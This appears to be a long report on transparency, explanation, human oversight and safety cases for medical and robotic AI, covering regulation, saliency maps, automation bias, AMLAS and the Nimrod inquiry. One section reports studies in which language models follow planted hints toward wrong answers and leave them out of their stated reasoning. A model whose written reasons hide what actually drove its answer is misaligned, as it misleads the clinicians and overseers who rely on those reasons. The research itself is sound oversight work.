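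The drafters debated whether a system should interpret its own behaviour, since its interpretation could be biased or wrong. The care robot's log does not rely on the robot's interpretation alone, because it records the handle force alongside the inference that she was standing. Winfield and colleagues waive level 4 for a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner because it has few behaviours and does not learn, but neither reason applies to the care robot.

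Transparency can conflict with privacy and security, as Winfield and colleagues acknowledge. A camera that films falls on the way to the bathroom also films people undressing. Deleting footage quickly protects residents but destroys evidence. Under the AI Act, makers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, while makers must keep technical documentation for ten years. If the family sued after a year, the design files would still exist but the log might not.

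### How much makers publish

Before buying a device, a hospital often has to rely on public documents. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the decision summaries that the FDA publishes for AI devices. The summaries omitted study participants' demographics for 95.5% of devices and reported no assessment of bias for 91.3%. The reported assessments mostly covered sex and age, and often left out race, body mass index and skin tone. Skin tone could matter for the learned pump because finger sensors can overestimate blood oxygen in people with dark skin.

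These figures cover only what the published summaries report. According to the study, companies may submit information to the FDA that the summaries omit, so a missing figure does not prove that a company skipped the test. But a hospital cannot tell from the summary whether the test was done.

European products show similar gaps. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored the public documentation of 14 medical AI products, which earned between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. The documentation specified inputs and outputs for all 14 products, but stated where the training data came from for only five and when it was collected for only three. Without these details, buyers cannot judge whether the training patients resembled their own, though a low score does not mean that a product works badly. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United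 States* (2023), van Leeuwen and colleagues found peer-reviewed performance information for only 36 of 100 AI products approved for sale in Europe.

European law requires little public information about medical AI. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* (2023) explains that the EU's medical device regulation requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, which leaves out most medical AI. When the article appeared, the EU's device database did not indicate which products used AI. Article 13 would not close this gap, because it gives information to organisations using a system, not to the public.

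### The US rule on decision-support tools

The US government made a kind of model card compulsory for much hospital software, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems, and certified products support care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to a government figure in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans.

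In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement. The California Department of Justice (2026) quotes ONC's reasons in a letter opposing the change. ONC argued that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information, and that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" opening or editing even one attribute. It also argued that the promised savings had not materialised, that other technology companies in healthcare faced no such rule, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

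California replied that hospitals wanted more information. Many had told a state inquiry that began in 2022 that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were ethical and unbiased. California also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, not bedside clinicians.

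Neither side measured how much people used the cards. The survey shows that people value transparency, not that they read the cards. ONC relied on a lack of public evidence less than a year after the requirement began, but a purchasing committee that rejects a tool after reading its card may leave no public record. One careful reading before purchase could protect thousands of patients, so even if few nurses used the cards, that would be weak evidence that the cards were useless.

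California's letter cites a case that Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. A widely used algorithm selected patients for extra care, using healthcare costs as a substitute for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of illness, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. No nurse could have seen this from one patient's score, but a committee that knew the tool predicted costs could have asked whether costs were a fair measure of need.

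ONC issued the final rule, HTI-5, in October 2026. The rule keeps 20 of the 34 certification criteria that ONC had proposed to remove, but it removes the model cards. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), it also removes the related duties to keep the attributes up to date and to manage the risks of predictive tools, including monitoring for drift. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule. *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, confirms the December date.

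ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review and advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts. Large hospital groups can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have less bargaining power.

### Trade secrets and outdated documents

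Companies also resist disclosure because competitors could benefit from it. Hospitals told California that vendors kept important information behind "proprietary walls". *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness with Three Medical AI Tools* (2022) reports anecdotal evidence that business constraints were a major obstacle to transparency for the three products it assessed.

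The objection has some force for source code, weights and details of a costly dataset. It is much weaker for error rates, intended patients and known failures, which a hospital needs most and which would not let a rival copy the product. Disclosure can also vary by reader. Winfield and colleagues envisage that certifiers would see source code at the higher levels, and a regulator or investigator can examine such material in confidence. Similarly, Article 13 of the AI Act entitles deployers to information about performance and limits but does not list source code or weights.

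Documents can also become wrong. If the pump's maker retrains the network in March, a card from January describes a different product. Version numbers, dates and a duty to update the card with each release can address this, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write that duty into their contracts. Updating the card with each release does not help when the patients change but the software stays the same. If a surgical ward starts admitting many people with kidney disease, the card can be accurate about the maker's tests and still understate the danger on that ward. To find this out, the hospital would have to use its own logs to compare the pump's proposals with what happened to the patients.

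## Whether explanations and human supervision catch errors

An *explanation* is an account of why a system produced a particular output. It can be a coloured patch on an X-ray or a paragraph of reasons beside a diagnosis. Regulators and makers often count explanations as a safety measure. They argue that explanations show how a system reasons, which lets the people supervising it spot wrong reasoning and so makes it safer.

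The argument fails if explanations are not *faithful*, that is, if they do not reflect what drove the output. It also fails if people read a faithful explanation and still accept a wrong answer. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in medicine.

### How heat maps and feature scores work

For a picture, the usual explanation is a *heat map*, also called a saliency map, which colours the pixels that most affect the output. The simplest kind reuses the calculus of training. Instead of adjusting the weights, a program keeps them fixed and works out how the output f changes when each pixel changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, gives an example with only two inputs:

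f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here the "map" is the two weights. If w₁ is 5 and w₂ is 0.1, a small change to the first input moves the output fifty times as much as the same change to the second, so the first input appears bright and the second dark. In a deep network, the sensitivities also depend on the picture, so each picture has its own map.

A pixel can be important to the network's decision even if changing it slightly barely affects the score. If the robot arm's camera has a worker in full view, the score may already be 0.999, and no small change to any pixel would move it much. The map could then be faint across the worker's face even though the arm stopped because of the face.

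Engineers often use *feature scores* to explain outputs based on a short list of measurements, such as the pump's inputs. A popular method called SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each one makes. Suppose the pump would propose 1.0 millilitre an hour for an average patient, 0.7 if it had only this patient's breathing rate, 0.8 if it had only her blood oxygen, and 0.4 with both. Breathing rate lowers the proposal by 0.3 when it is added first and by 0.4 when it is added second, so its score is −0.35. The same calculation gives blood oxygen a score of −0.25, and the two scores add up to the full drop of 0.6.

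Such scores identify the inputs that mattered, but not what the network has learned about them. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), citing Ghassemi and colleagues, warns that this can make a model seem to reason like a human when it actually relies on a shortcut. A bright patch over a lung might mean that the network responded to fluid, or to a tube that doctors insert only in very ill patients.

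### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, which wipes out everything it learned, and drawing the map again. A map that hardly changes cannot have been showing what the network learned. In a second check, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed.

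The failure comes from how these methods compute the map. Guided Backpropagation alters the plain sensitivities by setting negative values to zero as it works backwards through the layers. This tends to leave the outlines of objects whatever the weights are. The result looks convincing because people recognise objects by their outlines. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't alter the sensitivities did respond to random weights.

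*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the check's result depends on the pictures used. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures that the researchers built with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original check therefore doesn't prove a method useless, and passing it doesn't prove much either, since nobody knows what the correct map for a real network would look like.

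### The stated reasoning of language models

The steps a language model writes before its answer, called its *chain of thought*, look like a record of how it reached that answer. To test whether they are, researchers change something and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change with it.

Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions, each with an added hint that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, counting only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Depending on the model, 39.7% to 89.9% of explanations mentioned the hint. In a keyword search, Young found such mentions in about 87.5% of the models'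 working text but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so a doctor who read only the final answers would miss most of them.

Researchers have also deleted the stated reasons to see whether the answer changes. When Afolabi and colleagues removed one reasoning step at a time, the answer changed in only about 10% of cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions, then removed each concept from the question. Only 23.3% of removals changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and add the reasons afterwards.

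Redundant evidence could also explain the deletion results. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a white patch on the X-ray, a model could use all three to diagnose pneumonia and still give the same answer with any one removed. Easy questions probably have more of these redundant clues, and models mostly get easy questions right. The deletion tests therefore seem to be weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than the cases where models followed hints without mentioning them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also notes that the Afolabi study is small and covers only multiple-choice questions.

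A model's written reasoning steps do sometimes determine its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and made it continue from there. When the mistake was a wrong number, the small model Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics but 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic. It could apparently solve the easy problems without its written steps.

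Someone reading a model's reasoning may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar-looking self-checks in a model's solution to a geometry problem. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read such solutions did poorly at identifying the important steps.

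Faithfulness varies so much with the model and the task that results from one model are little guide to another. If the pump's makers put written reasons on its screen, they would have to test for themselves whether those reasons are faithful, and repeat the test after each update.

### Whether people spot the errors

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested the second step of the argument with 457 US hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw predictions from both a standard model and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half also saw heat maps. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change in percentage points.

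| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that difference could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit is possible, but a full recovery is not. The problem was visible in the heat maps, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

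The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reports a smaller experiment with a similar result. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

Written reasons improved diagnostic accuracy in one recent trial. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

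The study's figures make it doubtful that GPT-4's written reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time with the plain answer. Some of the gain from the reasoning may reflect better advice, because GPT-4 got 80% of cases right when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The gain remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but not in a comparison restricted to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. The reasoning may have helped mainly by persuading radiologists to accept correct answers, which is useful but doesn't catch errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice most often with a third format, a ranked list of five diagnoses, where they adopted a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time.

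### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A nurse commits the first kind of error if she accepts a dangerous drug rate the machine recommends, and the second if she overlooks a patient's shallow breathing because no alarm has sounded.

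*Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the first kind in 27 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a category for each image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was simulated and its error rate was very high, so the figures may not apply in a real clinic.

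Training does not seem to be enough for physicians to catch AI errors reliably. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Consulting ChatGPT's suggestions was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. After adjustment, physicians offered suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those offered error-free suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

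In a study by Gaube and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice lowered accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when each correction took extra work.

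This suggests making checks easier, which some evidence supports. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. For the pump, showing the patient's weight, kidney function and the standard dose for both might help more than a SHAP score, because the nurse can compare that dose with the proposed one in seconds. People also over-rely less if they must decide before seeing the AI's answer, though *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) notes that such designs make systems less pleasant to use.

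Another option is to warn people which answers look doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases, again with errors planted in three. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the cues. The traffic light is a second automatic check, so it helps only to the extent that the other models don't share ChatGPT's mistakes.

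Not every study finds that doctors defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information before specialist visits. The trial found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's reports and those who did not. This suggests that doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but the comparison did not test what doctors do when the AI is wrong.

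### Loss of skill

A supervisor has to be able to do the task well enough to notice a mistake, and long use of AI might erode that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the detector was introduced, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after.

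Zhou cautions that the study was observational, the patients before and after differed, and only 19 doctors took part. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell too, but not significantly.

However, a longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unaided detection at one centre over three years, based on more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. On present evidence, skill loss is a reasonable worry but not an established effect. Hospitals can watch for it by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking the results.

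### What to demand instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, makers should stop explaining opaque models and use *interpretable* ones, which people can follow from input to output. She reasoned that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that interpretable models are generally less accurate, especially when the inputs are meaningful measurements. Her approach suits the pump well, because a dosing rule that adds points for age, weight, kidney function and breathing rate would fit on a card, and a pharmacist could check every line. It suits the arm's camera less well, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use.

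The philosopher Alex John London took a different view the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and many treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that medicine should ask for careful evidence that a system is accurate in its intended use rather than insist on an explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They described explaining individual decisions to clinicians or patients with current methods as a false hope, and recommended thorough validation instead.

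The experiments mostly support London and Ghassemi where a clinician is deciding about one patient. But a trial can establish accuracy only for patients like those in it, and Rudin's approach partly fills that gap. If nobody tested the pump on patients with failing kidneys, a pharmacist could still read the points rule's line for kidney function and judge whether it lowers the dose enough, which no one could do by looking at a neural network's weights.

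Some people also defend explanations as useful to other readers. An engineer who looks at a thousand heat maps can notice that they highlight bone in nearly every patient over 80, a pattern that a clinician seeing a handful of cases could easily miss. She can then test whether the network relies on bone by blanking it out and rerunning the network. An accident investigator can do the same with the saved pictures from a care robot. A patient whose insurer refuses treatment needs a stated reason in order to contest the refusal. Unlike a nurse with a patient in pain, all three have time to study the explanation, and the engineer and the investigator can check whether it is true.

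### Human supervision under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a requirement for high-risk systems. As the text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy puts it, people must be able to oversee such systems "effectively" while they are in use. The maker must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its supervisors to:

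- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, which few safety rules do. However, awareness of the bias is a weak remedy if physicians who have just completed a 20-hour course still follow planted errors. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch. A maker could argue that it had complied by supplying a clear screen, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button, without measuring whether supervisors notice mistakes.

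Supervisors also need time to check what the AI proposes. Suppose a nurse looks after six patients for a 12-hour shift, and each patient's pump proposes a new rate once an hour. If she needs five minutes to recalculate each of the 72 proposed rates, she spends half her shift on it. If the pumps set a new rate every minute, she can't check each one, and can only watch the patients and intervene when something looks wrong.

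Human reaction time limits how well a supervisor can prevent injuries from the robot arm. If a supervisor needs one second to notice a danger and press the stop button, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 1.5 metres before it begins to brake. The button is still useful for a jam or a strange noise, but protecting a worker's head requires an automatic monitor, which a later section covers.

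### Estimating the errors that remain

The value of a reviewer depends on how many errors she catches and how many she introduces. If N is the number of proposals, e the share that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous ones she catches, and h the share of safe ones she turns into dangerous ones by mistake, then

dangerous rates reaching patients = N·e·(1 − c) + N·(1 − e)·h

Suppose each of the two wards from earlier has 10,000 proposals. Of these, 200 (1 in 50) are dangerous on the kidney ward and 10 (1 in 1,000) on the surgical ward. Suppose also that the nurse's own mistakes make 1 in 2,000 safe proposals dangerous, which adds about 5 on each ward. The table's catch rates of 20% and 45% are roughly those of the least and most experienced radiologists when they were given wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment. The 80% rate is an optimistic assumption.

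| Share of errors caught | Left on kidney ward (200 without review) | Left on surgical ward (10 without review) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 165 | 13 |
| 45% | 115 | 10 or 11 |
| 80% | 45 | 7 |

On the kidney ward, review helps at every catch rate, but even the optimistic one leaves 45 dangerous rates. On the surgical ward, a poor reviewer introduces slightly more errors than she removes. The catch rates come from a different task, in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. People may be less watchful when errors are rare, so the real catch rates could be lower.

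A second nurse who sees the same proposal with the same persuasive explanation is likely to miss the same errors as the first. If two nurses each caught 45% of errors independently, they would together miss about 60 of the 200 dangerous proposals on the kidney ward, compared with 110 for one nurse, but the shared explanation makes their checks less independent. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, and it requires them to verify the match separately. A hospital could get the same benefit by having the second nurse calculate the dose before seeing either the pump's proposal or her colleague's answer.

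All of these estimates depend on c, which a hospital can measure by planting known errors among the proposals in a simulator and counting how many the nurses catch. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into scans of real luggage.

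## How an assurance case turns evidence into a safety argument

A hospital that measures how many planted errors its nurses catch has one piece of evidence about the pump. It may also have test results, logs, a model card and the maker's design documents. None of these alone shows that the pump is safe enough to use, so someone has to explain how together they support that conclusion. An *assurance case*, which engineers often call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and says it has since spread to railways, aviation, cars and medicine.

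### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pump never delivers more than 2 millilitres an hour". *Evidence* is a record of something people did or observed, such as a test report. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on without showing that it is true, such as that a trained nurse sets up the pump.

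A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types. Suppose the evidence for the 2-millilitre claim is a laboratory test of 500 runs. A report that the pump delivered 3 millilitres on a ward is a *rebutting* defeater, because it suggests the claim is false. A badly calibrated flow meter in the laboratory is an *undermining* defeater, because it makes the evidence unreliable. If all 500 runs used a full battery, that is an *undercutting* defeater, because the results may be correct but don't establish what the pump does on a low battery.

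Engineers build an assurance case by breaking a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. Hawkins does this for an insulin pump, starting from the claim that it is "adequately safe for routine use". He first defines the pump by a design document, routine use by the user's guide, and "adequately safe" as meaning that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. He then makes a separate claim for each hazard in the pump's hazard log: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection.

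This argument works only if the log is complete, and in the example it isn't. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the developers add that hazard and a fourth claim. Hawkins responds to other doubts in different ways. If users might modify the pump, the developers can rebut that concern with tests showing that it is tamper-proof. If the design document might not match the pumps that leave the factory, they have to justify their confidence in it, for example by describing who reviews it. If users might ignore the guide, the case needs evidence from operation, such as training records and audits, which will not exist until the pumps are in use. Users also need a way to report hazards that nobody foresaw.

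*Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) is the most common way to draw such an argument. The main claim, called a goal, is in a rectangle at the top. An arrow leads down to a parallelogram containing the strategy, such as "argue over each hazard in the log", and further arrows lead to rectangles with the smaller claims. Each branch ends in a circle that identifies a piece of evidence, or in a small diamond if the work is unfinished. Boxes at the side hold definitions and assumptions. A dotted arrow marks a challenge, and a cross over the challenge shows that somebody has answered it. The drawing helps a reviewer find the step she doubts, but it can make a weak argument look tidy.

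### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) helps engineers decide which claims to make about a learned component and what evidence to collect. Its method, developed at the University of York, has six stages, each with an argument template in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) that engineers fill in.

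| Stage | What engineers do | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | Descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component's role |
| Safety requirements | Turn those into measurable targets | The targets, and expert reviews or simulations that support them |
| Data | Collect separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Data requirements, a log of how the data were produced, and validation results |
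| Training | Train candidate models and select one | A log of decisions, and internal test results |
| Verification | Check the model independently of its developers | Test results or mathematical proofs, and a log of how the data stayed hidden |
| Deployment | Install the model and test the whole system | Test results for realistic scenarios, and a log of expected errors |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian detector for emergency braking in cars and counts 34 pieces of documentation. Engineers often repeat the stages, since they may have to return to the data or even the requirements after a failed test.

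The data stage partly makes up for the missing written specification. Engineers state how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then check that the data meet those requirements. Hawkins and colleagues describe a network that recognises 43 kinds of road sign. Combining these with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction gives 16,856 cases, and a systematic check would reveal gaps, such as no examples of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. They also cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

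Developers must not see the verification data. If they learn that the network missed a particular crouching worker, they can retrain it until it detects that worker, without making it any better at detecting crouching workers in general.

AMLAS concentrates on networks trained on labelled data and then frozen, so it largely doesn't cover robots that keep learning while in use. It also assumes that the system's safety requirements are already defined and correct. Adler and Kläs, two Fraunhofer researchers writing for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, point out that it doesn't define "sufficiently safe" either, so engineers have to supply that threshold.

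### A worked example: detecting a person near a robot arm

*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes a real system in which a neural network tracks workers on camera and the robot slows down or stops depending on where they are. The packing arm from earlier sections could work similarly. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show the reasoning.

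The hazard is the arm moving with a worker within its reach. Suppose the company's risk assessment allows the arm to strike a worker at most once in a million hours, and reserves half of this allowance for failures of the brakes, wiring and other parts. Missed detections may then cause at most 0.0000005 strikes per hour. The number they cause is

strikes per hour = approaches per hour × chance of missing the person × chance that a missed person is struck

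Workers come within 1.5 metres of the arm five times an hour. If the arm is at full speed, the cautious assumption is that it hits everyone the camera misses. The camera must then miss no more than 1 person in 10 million, and no practical test could demonstrate a miss rate that low.

The company therefore changes the design. It keeps the old laser scanner but uses it to slow the arm for any object within 1.5 metres, including trolleys. The camera stops the arm completely for people. Slowing the arm also helps because, as *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (2021) notes, fast motion requires larger safety zones, which can interfere with shared work. Suppose a slow arm strikes only 1 in 10,000 of the people it fails to stop for, because the rest move out of the way. The permitted miss rate is then 0.0000005 ÷ (5 × 0.0001), or 1 in 1,000.

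The arm has half a second to stop, of which braking takes 0.3 seconds. The requirement for the learned component is therefore the sample specification from earlier (999 of every 1,000 people, in light from 100 to 1,000 lux) with a time limit of 0.2 seconds added. The case could rest on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirement is strict enough | Risk assessment, a count of approaches over several weeks, braking measurements, and trials with a slowed arm |
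| The data represent this workplace | A table of pictures by posture, clothing, light and obstruction, and an independent check of the labels |
| The network meets the requirement | Results on recordings that the developers never saw, broken down by posture and clothing |
| It still does so when installed | Staged approaches from behind a clear barrier, timed on the arm's own computer |
| It will continue to do so | A light sensor that stops the arm below 100 lux, a log of missed detections, and a rule to retest after any change |

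*The network may miss a person in all five pictures for the same reason.* The camera takes 25 pictures a second, so it takes five in 0.2 seconds, and the arm stops if the network finds a person in at least three. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar majority vote for a pedestrian detector that is required to be 80% accurate but cannot achieve this on every picture. If errors in different pictures were independent, a network that found the person in 95.3% of pictures would meet the 999-in-1,000 target. But a worker in grey overalls against a grey wall is hard to see in all five, so the errors are not independent. This weakens the argument that accuracy on single pictures shows how reliably the network detects a person over a whole approach. The developers can instead count missed approaches directly, testing with workers in every kind of clothing used on the site. The next section covers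 how many approaches such a test needs.

In the staged trials, workers reach in from behind a crate with only a gloved hand showing, and the camera misses 6 of 200. This 3% miss rate is thirty times the limit for the component, which rebuts the claim that the network meets its requirement. The developers could retrain the network with added pictures of gloved hands and repeat the tests with new recordings. Alternatively, the company could install a fixed panel where the crates stood so that nobody can reach in from there. The panel is easier to check than a retrained network, but the assurance case would then have to include inspections showing that the panel is still in place.

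With both defeaters answered, the weakest part of the case is probably the assumption that a slow arm strikes only 1 in 10,000 of the people the network fails to detect. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, missed detections will cause ten times as many strikes as expected, even though the network meets its requirement. The case states this assumption explicitly so that a reviewer can question it, but that doesn't make the figure more reliable.

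### Cases written to confirm a conclusion

On 2 September 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a defence ministry team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The work had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. According to the extracts in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and this assumption fatally undermined the process.

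MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the Nimrod inquiry as evidence that safety cases can create a paperwork culture, in which employees write elaborate arguments instead of making the system safer. But Haddon-Cave objected to how people had prepared this safety case, not to the use of safety cases. He concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss, as the passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* show.

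Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more generally that safety cases encourage *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for support for a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. A company that has to argue that its product is safe will collect reasons to think so. In *NYTimes*, a mailing-list thread named after a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) contrasts this with a prescribed process, where the company has to carry out fixed steps and does not choose what to show the regulator. Others in the thread discussed her concern that regulators may adopt the applicant's way of thinking. Ladkin (2014) asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf do not suffer badly from the same bias.

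Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the claim that companies write them only after development ends, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

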